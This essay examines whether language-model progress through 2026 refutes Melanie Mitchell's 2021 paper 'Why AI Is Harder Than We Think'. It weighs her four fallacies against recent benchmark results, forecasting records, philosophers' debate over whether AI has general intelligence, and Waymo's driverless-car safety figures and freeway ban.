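# Do advances in language models refute Melanie Mitchell's "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think"?

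## What did Mitchell argue in 2021, and what would refute it?

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers, companies and journalists have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that machines with general intelligence were close. She traces this mistake to four fallacies about what intelligence is. She posted the paper in April 2021, and it became a chapter of *Mind Design III* in 2023. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since improved so much that some researchers think such machines already exist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Even if they are right, whether that refutes Mitchell depends on what she claimed.

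Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Since the late 1980s, she has studied how people and machines form abstract concepts and draw analogies. She also writes about AI for general readers, most fully in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

The present dispute is about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that developers train to predict the next word of text. This first training produces a model that continues any passage plausibly, but that does not make it helpful or accurate, as IEEE points out in *Large language models*. Developers therefore usually train it further to converse and carry out tasks, using examples of instructions and people's judgments of its answers. A reasoning model is an LLM that has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers.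 When Mitchell wrote, the best-known LLM was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. She mentions it once, and most of her examples are older: chess and Go programs, and IBM's question-answering system Watson.

### Springs and winters

Mitchell opens with self-driving cars, which several companies had promised for 2020. She then quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who feared in 1984 that funding for the whole field would collapse if autonomous vehicles failed to appear.

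Mitchell describes a cycle of "AI springs," when an apparent breakthrough brings confident predictions and heavy investment, and "AI winters," when progress stalls and funding and jobs disappear. The first spring began in the late 1950s with the perceptron, an early neural network that the US Navy expected would one day walk, talk and be conscious. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robot of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. Then in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few kinds of problem a perceptron could solve, official reviews in Britain and the United States were very negative, and both countries cut funding sharply.

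A second spring followed in the early 1980s, built largely on expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. They proved brittle, often failing in situations their makers had not anticipated, because the specialists had relied on everyday knowledge that they never thought to write down. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, the field's reputation was so low that she was told to keep the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. The spring in which she wrote her paper started around 2010 with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on very large amounts of data. In surveys from 2016 and 2018, AI researchers' median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2060.

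Mitchell's history relies on bold forecasts by famous men, whose colleagues may not have agreed with them. Nearly all the computer scientists in a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973 expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years, according to a summary that the foundation Open Philanthropy cites. They split roughly between twenty years, fifty, and more. The damning British review came out the same year, so the respondents may have been unusually pessimistic. Even so, overconfidence seems to have been more common among the field's most outspoken members than in the field as a whole.

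### The four fallacies

The first fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence." Commentators hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems," and GPT-3 was later called a "step toward general intelligence." The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, which means treating any improvement in a program, however real, as progress along a path that ends in general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was "making progress towards landing on the moon." Hubert Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle on this supposed path.

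The scope of this argument is less clear than the monkey analogy suggests. In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a report on a workshop where Mitchell presented the same argument, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) wrote cautiously that advances in narrow AI "may not apply" to general AI. Some advances might therefore apply, and early critics thought GPT-3 was one of them. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, accepted that the first-step fallacy is real but denied that GPT-3 belonged on the list with chess. The reviewer's admittedly crude guess was that chess amounted to 0.001 percent of general intelligence and GPT-3 to 1 percent. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* pointed to few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a handful of examples. The reviewer's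 numbers are worth little, but the objection is serious because a system that people train on one task and then find doing many others is not narrow in the way Deep Blue was.

The second fallacy, "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard," is the assumption that the tasks people find easy or hard are also easy or hard for machines. Researchers at DeepMind described the board game Go, which their program AlphaGo had mastered, as one of "the most challenging of domains." Mitchell, following the psychologist Gary Marcus, asks for whom it is challenging. A child can play charades, which takes acting, language and a grasp of what other people are thinking, and she judged those abilities "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today." This is an example of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that adult reasoning tasks are easier for machines than the perception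 and movement of a one-year-old. Moravec argued that evolution has refined seeing and moving over a billion years, and that people do not notice how much work they involve because they happen without conscious effort. Deliberate reasoning, in his account, is hard for us because it is recent and less developed.

Mitchell lists "solving complex mathematical problems" among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, and "carrying on a conversation" among the hardest. If she is right, we should expect AI to succeed at mathematics, while a fluent chatbot is harder to reconcile with her argument. The paradox is not entirely reassuring, though, because if chess and Go were easy all along, as the Effective Altruism Forum commenter observed, then mathematics and physics may be too.

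The third fallacy is "the lure of wishful mnemonics," a term McDermott coined in 1976 for the mistake programmers make when they name a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it did. Mitchell's examples include an IBM executive who said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. She extends the idea to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. One is called General Language Understanding Evaluation, and when a Microsoft model beat the human score on tests of this sort, one headline was that it had outperformed humans in natural-language understanding. She argues that many such tests allow shortcuts, meaning that a system can use statistical patterns in the questions to get right answers without having the skill the test is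 named for.

Mitchell's warning about wishful mnemonics is more advice about language than a charge of faulty logic. When the host of The Jim Rutt Show objected in 2021 that they were not really a fallacy, she conceded that "fallacy" might not be the right word and called them a cousin of one (*Transcript of Currents 036*).

The label of the fourth fallacy, "Intelligence is all in the brain," is a more serious problem. Mitchell's target is the view that the mind is a kind of computer, for which the body merely supplies input and carries out instructions. She quotes a philosopher's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second are probably enough to match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software, and adds: "No body needed!" She counters with embodied cognition, the view that thought depends on the body, its senses, its actions and its emotions. She cites evidence that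 the brain structures for thinking are richly linked to those for sensing and moving, and that people build many abstract concepts out of bodily ones, as everyday metaphors show. She also doubts that a machine could be superintelligent yet lack common sense, like the imaginary one that turns all of Earth's resources into paperclips, because human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self. "It's not at all clear that these attributes can be separated," she writes. In the workshop report, this became a separate fallacy, the fifth.

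But all of that evidence is about humans. As the LessWrong reviewer and the poster on the Effective Altruism Forum both replied, it may well show that human thought needs a body without showing that every kind of thought does. Saying that intelligence could exist without a body takes one side of an unsettled scientific question, which isn't the same as reasoning badly. Mitchell has since taken a more neutral position. In an interview, Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she called herself agnostic on whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought having one makes learning more efficient.

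The paper ends with common sense, which Mitchell presents as a recurring obstacle for AI. Common sense combines knowledge with the ability to use it in new situations. Mitchell breaks it into the "core" knowledge that infants have, perhaps from birth, of space, time, causality, objects and other living agents; the ability to abstract from particular cases to general concepts; and the ability to draw analogies with past experience. Earlier researchers tried to supply the knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, for instance, stored everyday truths, such as that nobody can be in two places at once, as statements in logic, but it did not give computers common sense. "No one yet knows how to capture such knowledge or abilities in machines," Mitchell concludes, and she recommends studying how young children acquire them.

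### Three kinds of claim

"Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" diagnoses bad reasoning about AI, makes several claims about what machines could not do in 2021, and gives an outlook for the field. Evidence can refute one of these parts without refuting the others.

Mitchell argued that it is unsound to infer general intelligence from a feat in one domain, what is hard for machines from what is hard for people, or a skill from the name of a test. An unsound inference can still reach a true conclusion, so the arrival of capable machines does not by itself show that the reasoning was sound. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, someone might have taken that as a reason to bet that computers would converse fluently within thirty years. They would have won the bet, but for a bad reason, since LLMs were not developed from Deep Blue's way of searching through chess positions. Evidence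 that such inferences usually work would count against Mitchell, for example if systems that improve at one kind of task regularly improve at unrelated ones. The thesis about the body is the exception because it concerns intelligence itself, so a single bodiless machine with general intelligence would refute it.

Besides diagnosing the fallacies, Mitchell claims that they are "at least in part why" humanlike intelligence always turns out to be harder to build than people think. This causal claim presupposes that it does turn out harder. If machines reached humanlike intelligence sooner than forecasters had said, there would be no disappointment to explain, and the paper's title would be wrong, however bad the reasoning had been.

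Mitchell's statements about machines describe the systems of 2021, as words like "today" and "yet" show. She wrote that deep-learning systems were brittle, that they often could not learn abstract concepts, and that charades was far out of their reach. A system that plays charades well in 2026 would make the last claim outdated, but would not show that it was wrong in 2021. The boldest of these statements is that it "seems clear" such systems do not understand the data they process, "at least not in the human sense." Two years later she treated the question as open. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a "heated debate" over whether LLMs understand language in any humanlike sense. Even in 2021, she called it "still a matter of debate" whether bigger networks and more data would be enough.

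Mitchell writes that the cycle of AI springs and winters "is likely to continue," and that while the field keeps advancing in relatively narrow areas, "the path toward human-level AI is less clear." She gives no date for human-level AI and no date by which the next winter should come. This makes her outlook hard to refute outright, although every further year of growth is evidence against it. At the time, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained of being unable to tell whether she expected human-level AI sooner or later than researchers who had given numerical forecasts. She had been more definite in her 2018 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, where she was "certain" that the latest forecasts of imminent human-level AI would fall short. She doesn't express that certainty in the 2021 paper, so it would be unfair to judge the paper by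 it.

### Human-level or humanlike?

Mitchell uses "human-level" and "humanlike" almost interchangeably, which makes the verdict harder still. A human-level machine does tasks as well as people do, while a humanlike machine does them using similar concepts and processes. She sets out to explain mistaken predictions about "human-level AI" and concludes by explaining why "humanlike intelligence" is so hard to capture. On The Jim Rutt Show, she explained the "AI" in her title in the human-level sense, by what it would do. Her examples were a robot housekeeper and a computer that can answer any question, as in *Star Trek*.

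AI has recently helped to prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Such a proof meets the human-level standard however the system found it, but it does not by itself show humanlike intelligence, because the system may have taken a route no person would. Mitchell's recent position draws on this distinction. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an interview with her, she regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human cognitive mechanisms. She could hold that view and still accept Chen and colleagues' claim that AI has human-level intelligence.

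In a 2021 footnote, Mitchell connected her outlook for "human-level AI" with her denial that machines understand "in the human sense." She argued that machines will need "the same basic knowledge about the world" that underlies our own thinking if they are to work with us in our human world. A poster on the Effective Altruism Forum thought she was wrongly assuming that general AI must resemble the human mind, and the footnote does not fully answer this objection. It gives a reason to want machines that know what people know about objects, causes and each other, but a machine might acquire and use that knowledge in a way quite unlike ours. Her outlook must therefore be tested against what machines can do, while her denial of understanding depends on how they do it.

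## Did progress in language models vindicate the forecasters she criticised?

Of the systems that Mitchell listed as supposed first steps, GPT-3 has the best claim to have been one. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word, and the company builds its current models in the same basic way, with more computing power and a great deal of further training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model of that name can fill in online forms, update customer records, research a topic and draft a summary of it, analyze scientific data, and build a website and check that it works. OpenAI also reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems range from undergraduate exercises to research questions. Deep Blue did not lead to anything similar. Its engineers could improve its chess, but that would not have taught it unrelated tasks, such as answering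 a letter.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence on the Effective Altruism Forum within days of the paper's publication, though he conceded that people underestimate how much harder a task becomes when there is little data to learn from. Others have defended scaling without addressing Mitchell, but their argument applies to her too. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued that existing systems would reach human level with further scaling, and that it was "strikingly plausible" they would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. The LessWrong post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* contrasts him with the AI researcher François Chollet, who held that LLMs only match patterns from the vast number of problems they have seen, so no amount of scaling would let them do an AI researcher's job. Aschenbrenner now looks closer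 to the truth. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and an intern is less than a researcher, but an automated intern is still a good part of the way to the automated researcher that Chollet said scaling would never produce.

Someone who simply shared the excitement about deep learning in 2021 would have forecast the next five years better than Mitchell did. Her own paper named the areas that were causing the most excitement, among them transformers that learn by prediction, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. She granted them "preliminary promise" but predicted that the cycle of springs and winters would continue. Transformers and reinforcement learning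 became the main ingredients of today's systems.

Recent progress has come from more than scaling up a single method, though. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd names four drivers: the initial training on text, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each problem, and software that lets a model act as an agent. Developers also train their models specifically on conversation, code and mathematics, so a model can be good at all three without having carried over what it learned from one to another. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people," a remark Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Some researchers, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, accept that scaling works but are betting that it will not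 be enough (Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). GPT-3 could therefore have been real progress even if the approach behind it falls short of general intelligence.

The most impressive progress has been in mathematics, and it fits neither side's argument neatly. Mitchell's own list of easy and hard tasks would lead one to expect success there. But as Bill Benzon pointed out in a 2022 reply to Ngo on the Effective Altruism Forum, chess and Go have a finite board and a finite number of moves at each turn, whereas mathematics is "radically open-ended and unbounded." OpenAI reports that Astra has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems, and Chen and colleagues note that LLMs have worked with leading mathematicians to prove theorems. Even if such a system could do nothing but mathematics, it would not be narrow in the way a chess program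 is.

### Does such breadth amount to general intelligence?

Chen and colleagues think it does. Their article appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and although they were not answering Mitchell's paper, her outlook had failed within five years if they are right. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have general intelligence, and we credit them with it because of how they behave, talk and solve problems. We do not look inside their heads first.
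2. Machines deserve the same standard. No individual person is perfect, can do everything or outthinks all other people, so general intelligence cannot require any of that. Nor does it require a mind that works like ours.
3. It does require breadth, which means ability in many domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, which means strong performance within them. Current LLMs have both.
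4. When a person shows such breadth and depth, general intelligence is the best explanation. It is therefore the best explanation for LLMs too.

Chen and colleagues rank the evidence for their claim about breadth and depth in three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in a summary for their university. The bottom tier is basic literacy and conversation, for which they cite a March 2025 test where judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The middle tier is expert performance, such as winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. In February the four researchers claimed only that LLMs had reached the lower two tiers.

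Chen and colleagues scorn "hypotheses that retreat before each new success." Mitchell could be accused of such a retreat on conversation, which she considered hard for AI and which chatbots have since made routine. The accusation is weaker on reliability, because in 2026 she still makes the complaint she made in 2021, that deep-learning systems make unpredictable errors in situations unlike their training data.

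Several philosophers objected to the article in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). Daniel Story pointed out that it starts from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later exempts LLMs from tasks that need a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar shift from general intelligence to "Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI), the field's name for a machine that has it. Kenny Easwaran doubted that generality is a single scale. People are clearly more general than thermostats, he wrote, but people and some artificial systems may just have "different ranges of generality," with neither more general than the other. If he is right, there is no continuum from narrow to general intelligence for an LLM to be far along, which would support Mitchell more than Chen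 and colleagues.

Tim Maudlin disputes the inference from intelligent behavior to intelligence. A machine could pass any test by keyboard if it looked up its answers in an enormous table with a good reply to everything a person could type, but nobody would call the machine intelligent, only the people who programmed it. Maudlin thinks we credit other people with intelligence because we have reason to believe they produce their answers in much the way we do. A large team of engineers built the LLM, and it never grew up or went to school. He argues that these facts are relevant evidence and that using them isn't prejudice. He compares the case to judging fruit in a grocery store by a quick look, which is sensible until you learn that someone has been making convincing fakes.

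The table does show that intelligent behavior doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is a poor model of an LLM. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible passages of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones far outnumber the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. A network of that size can't hold a stored answer to everything people might ask, so it must compute many of its answers from something more compact.

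Maudlin knows that nobody could build the table and calls its size irrelevant. He told another commenter that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute. He says the question is which explanation best fits all the evidence, and the evidence about how LLMs work internally does not all support his view. In the same Daily Nous discussion, Cameron Buckner pointed to experiments in which researchers intervene on a model's internal activity and find processing that they can responsibly call algorithmic.

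Vannacci (2026) takes a stricter position in *AI and the human mind*. He argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for human behavior, whereas statistical prediction of the next word is enough to explain what LLMs do. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only on evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain its behavior. No machine could meet this condition, because a machine's mechanism always explains what it does. By the same reasoning, people would not count as intelligent either once neuroscience fully explained their behavior.

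Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer better evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They describe an experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models still tended to give a confident verdict. Good judgment includes knowing when to withhold it, so this is evidence against human-level ability as well as humanlike thinking. They are less convincing on mathematics, where they play down AI's proofs partly on the grounds that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Obscurity cannot explain Astra's 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, though they would no doubt reply that this is just another benchmark.

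### How the forecasts turned out

Mitchell's examples of optimism include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in 2008 that "Human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s." Chen and colleagues take human-level AI to mean broad ability comparable to that of individual people. By that definition, it had arrived by early 2026, and Legg was right almost to the year.

Legg's own definition is harder to satisfy. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues apply that standard to current systems and find them too brittle, and too dependent on people to set up and correct their work. If they are right, Legg's forecast was too early, because the mid-2020s are nearly over and machines have not yet passed the human level. His forecast may still prove closer than those of the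 researchers in the surveys Mitchell cites, whose median estimates fell in 2040 or later.

The other recent forecasts on her list are vaguer or still have decades to go. Mark Zuckerberg's 2015 statement that Facebook wanted to beat humans at vision, hearing, language and "general cognition" within five to ten years was a company goal. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected programs to do almost everything within decades, including making new scientific discoveries, and they have begun to make them. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, thought superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. None of these statements looks foolish today. Mitchell gave no date of her own in the paper, but Carl Shulman wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 that she talked "here and there" of a century or more, and in 2023 he thought one of her tweets was backing away from that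 estimate. If he reported her correctly, Legg's forecast has so far held up better than hers.

Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off. They had expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September.

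But many of the people Mitchell criticised ran AI companies, and company leaders are the only group Todd found too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found something similar when they checked their own *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They put measurable progress at roughly 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, then raised that figure to about 75 percent in July.

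The leaders' record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five of its twelve predictions had come due by August 2026, and only one of those had come true, the Olympiad gold medal. The misses included a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and one by Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger and Todd disagree less than they appear to, because a prediction that comes true a year late is graded a miss in the ledger, while Todd considers it a near miss. On Todd's evidence, the leaders' recent forecasts have been wrong by months, whereas those of Simon and Shannon, whom Mitchell quotes from the 1960s, were wrong by decades.

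### Tasks and jobs

Mitchell was unconvinced by forecasts of this kind in June 2026. She wrote in The Yale Review that they rest on benchmark scores, which have a poor record of predicting success in the real world. She added that researchers test AI on separate tasks, such as classifying medical images, while most jobs require a person to understand how tasks relate to one another and to adapt as things change. Her point about jobs is harder to answer than her point about benchmarks, which does not apply to Todd's revenue figures because the $100 billion a year that companies earn comes from paying customers.

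She illustrates it with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. She writes that ten years later, AI has not replaced any radiologists and there is a dire shortage of them. Hinton has admitted that he was wrong, as Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* on the conservative site Townhall. The shortage shows that Hinton gave bad career advice, but it is much weaker evidence about whether machines read scans better than radiologists do, because by Mitchell's own argument a job involves more than its most testable task.

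Her more recent example is Amodei, who said in January 2026 that models might be six to twelve months from doing "all of what software engineers do end-to-end." The twelve months are not quite up. Latent Space's writers, who had early access to Astra and ran more than 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) through it on practical tasks, counted it among a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers." Their verdict is enthusiastic but follows a short trial, and Amodei's "all" is a demanding standard.

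OpenAI's own figures are a reason to doubt that models can yet do every part of any comparable job. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the company's models, scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes per task. Astra gets almost full marks on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but still loses more than a quarter of the marks at operating a computer, although Deep Blue could not have attempted any of these tasks.

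To support her point about jobs, Mitchell quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study information and society. They argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble the complex, context-dependent work that professionals do. They say that because the AI community relies on benchmarks, it "consistently overestimates the real-world impact of the technology." "Consistently" is hard to reconcile with Todd's scoring, in which superforecasters underestimated even the companies' revenue.

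Their claim about tasks is more plausible, and the way developers train models suggests why it might be true. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, so developers can let a model practice on huge numbers of such problems and reward every success. It is much harder to automatically grade a model's judgment of what a client needs. If easily measured tasks are unlike most professional work, even a near-perfect score in mathematics is weak evidence that a model can do that work. This is close to what Mitchell meant by her first fallacy.

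### Were they right for a good reason?

People also called Deep Blue and Watson first steps, but today's LLMs did not develop from either. Someone who said this of every impressive new system would have been wrong about those two and right about GPT-3, with no way to tell the cases apart by impressiveness alone. Mitchell is right to warn against that habit, but her warning doesn't fit Ngo, whose reason was that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples. That is evidence about a system's range, which an impressive result on a single task cannot provide.

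The LessWrong reviewer pointed out in 2021 that even the methods behind the game-playing programs carried over to other problems, which is how DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, a program that also plays Atari video games. But these problems were all of one type, where a program can search ahead through possible moves. GPT-3 could already attempt tasks that had little in common except that people write about them. In 2021 one could have distinguished the two kinds of progress by checking how much a system's new tasks differed from the ones its makers had trained it on, but Mitchell did not do this for GPT-3.

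## Can a machine trained mostly on text have common sense?

Mitchell named three things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines: making sense of what we see, carrying on a conversation, and walking down a crowded sidewalk without bumping into anyone. Chatbots have since made conversation routine. This counts against her list more than against Moravec's explanation of his paradox, which is that older abilities are harder to copy. Language is very young compared with seeing and moving, so by his explanation it should be one of the easier human abilities to copy. Mitchell counted conversation as hard because it feels effortless. Effortless abilities are usually old, but language is an exception, and age predicted the result better than effortlessness did. Moravec deserves slightly less credit than this suggests, since talking to someone also relies on older abilities,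 such as guessing what they want.

The supply of examples may matter more than age or effort. People have written down vast numbers of conversations, stories and proofs for a model to learn from, but hardly anyone records what their fingers do when they pick up a cup. If that is why chatbots became fluent so quickly, then how hard a task is for machines depends partly on what people happen to have recorded.

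Moravec's paradox may also partly reflect which tasks researchers choose to study. They have little reason to work on a task that is easy for both people and machines, such as telling whether a light is on, or one that is hopeless for both, such as forecasting the weather on a given day next year. That leaves the tasks where people and machines differ, which will seem to support the paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general. But if difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are simply unrelated, the people Mitchell criticised were still wrong to infer one from the other.

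One of her examples of that mistake is a rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher. He said in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future." Driving is a good test of this rule because it consists largely of such judgments.

### Ten million cars by 2020

The forecasts Mitchell quotes at the start of her paper were badly wrong. In 2016 Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Tesla's Elon Musk promised over a million within a year. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

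Still, the public can ride in driverless cars. Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 rides that month, according to the state data analyzed in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Waymo's driverless cars also crash less often than people do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit research organization, found that they had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. This counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026),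 which dates the crash reports to between July 2021 and December 2024, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Waymo itself reports an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Avoiding pedestrians is about as close as a car can come to Mitchell's example of a crowded sidewalk, and Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injure them.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, describes the two incidents the department cited. On November 5, three of the cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo says the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or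 collisions. But the company had already stopped freeway rides in May because its cars were driving into construction zones, and had issued a software recall for 3,871 vehicles before resuming them in July.

Waymo's cars have also had trouble outside construction zones. In April an empty car detected a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and kept going, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The freeway recall was the company's sixth, and earlier ones dealt with stopped school buses, chains and gates, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The cars also still depend on remote staff, who helped them 161,824 times in California from July to September, or about once every 200 miles, by Hubbard's figures.

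A person who sees cones, workers and a police car across the lanes knows within a second roughly what is going on, even if the arrangement is new to them. By Ng's rule, AI should have mastered this by now. Mitchell's account of brittleness fits these failures well. But human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted, as the institute's president, David Harkey, pointed out. A machine that is none of these can be safer on average even if it misreads scenes that any adult would understand. In the terms used earlier, Waymo's driving is better than human-level by the crash figures but not humanlike.

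Mitchell's abstract also mentions housekeeping robots. Waymo's success is weak evidence about them, because a self-driving car mainly has to avoid objects, whereas a housekeeping robot has to handle them, including soft, fragile and unfamiliar ones, in homes without lanes or traffic signs.

### From human bodies to machines

Robotaxis have a body of sorts, in that they sense the world, move through it and get some feedback from it, although Mitchell considered that feedback "quite limited" in 2021. An LLM has none of this, yet it can explain why a driver must not pass police cars that are holding back traffic. Mitchell's definition of common sense has two parts, knowledge and the ability to use it in new situations. The LLM has more of the knowledge than the robotaxi, and having a body did not give the robotaxi enough of the ability.

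This complicates her fourth fallacy, the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She traces it to early AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who proposed that a system for manipulating symbols, such as a digital computer, has everything it needs for general intelligent action. She argues that neural network researchers later gave up the symbols but still treated the body as irrelevant. She compares their networks to a brain in a vat, which takes in data and puts out instructions without acting on the world.

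She begins her argument against them with evidence that human thinking draws on the body, quoting the neuroscientist Don Tucker: "There are no brain parts for disembodied cognition." She also argues that emotions, and even the irrational biases of our social lives, help make intelligence possible. If nobody can separate all this from the rest of intelligence, even a network as large as the brain may fall short of human-level AI.

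As her early critics pointed out, the evidence is about people. To reach a conclusion about machines, Mitchell must also assume that a machine can only become as capable as we are by having what we have. She gives no argument for this assumption, and LLMs are evidence against it. In The Yale Review, she writes that an LLM has no body, no conception of itself as a self and no desires of its own, but she also credits large AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If she is right about both, at least some of what we call intelligence can exist without the attributes she doubted could be separated from it.

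Mitchell is also unfair in criticising a philosopher's estimate of the brain's computing power. The philosopher added that the right software "may be very hard to create." The hardware estimate could still be correct even if a machine needed a body and had to learn by moving around in the world before it had the right software.

Mitchell's criticism applies better to Geoffrey Hinton. He predicted that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections, as in the brain. The largest networks then had only billions, but he was sure "the hardware people will fix that." Larger networks did handle documents much better, but developers also added much further training, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

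### The alien, the vat and Stephen Hawking

Chen and colleagues argue that requiring a body for intelligence is a bias in favor of humans. In a passage that a commenter quotes on Daily Nous, they point out that we would call a brain kept alive in a vat intelligent, and also a disembodied alien that talked to us by radio. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Chen and colleagues conclude, "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence."

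Will Conner, the commenter, calls himself a novice but raises good objections. As he understands it, people who think general intelligence requires a body mean that it requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, not that flesh is special. He also objects that the alien and the brain seem intelligent, whereas Chen and colleagues need them to be *generally* intelligent. He adds that Hawking was an embodied human being who acted on his own goals with technological help, not a brain in a vat.

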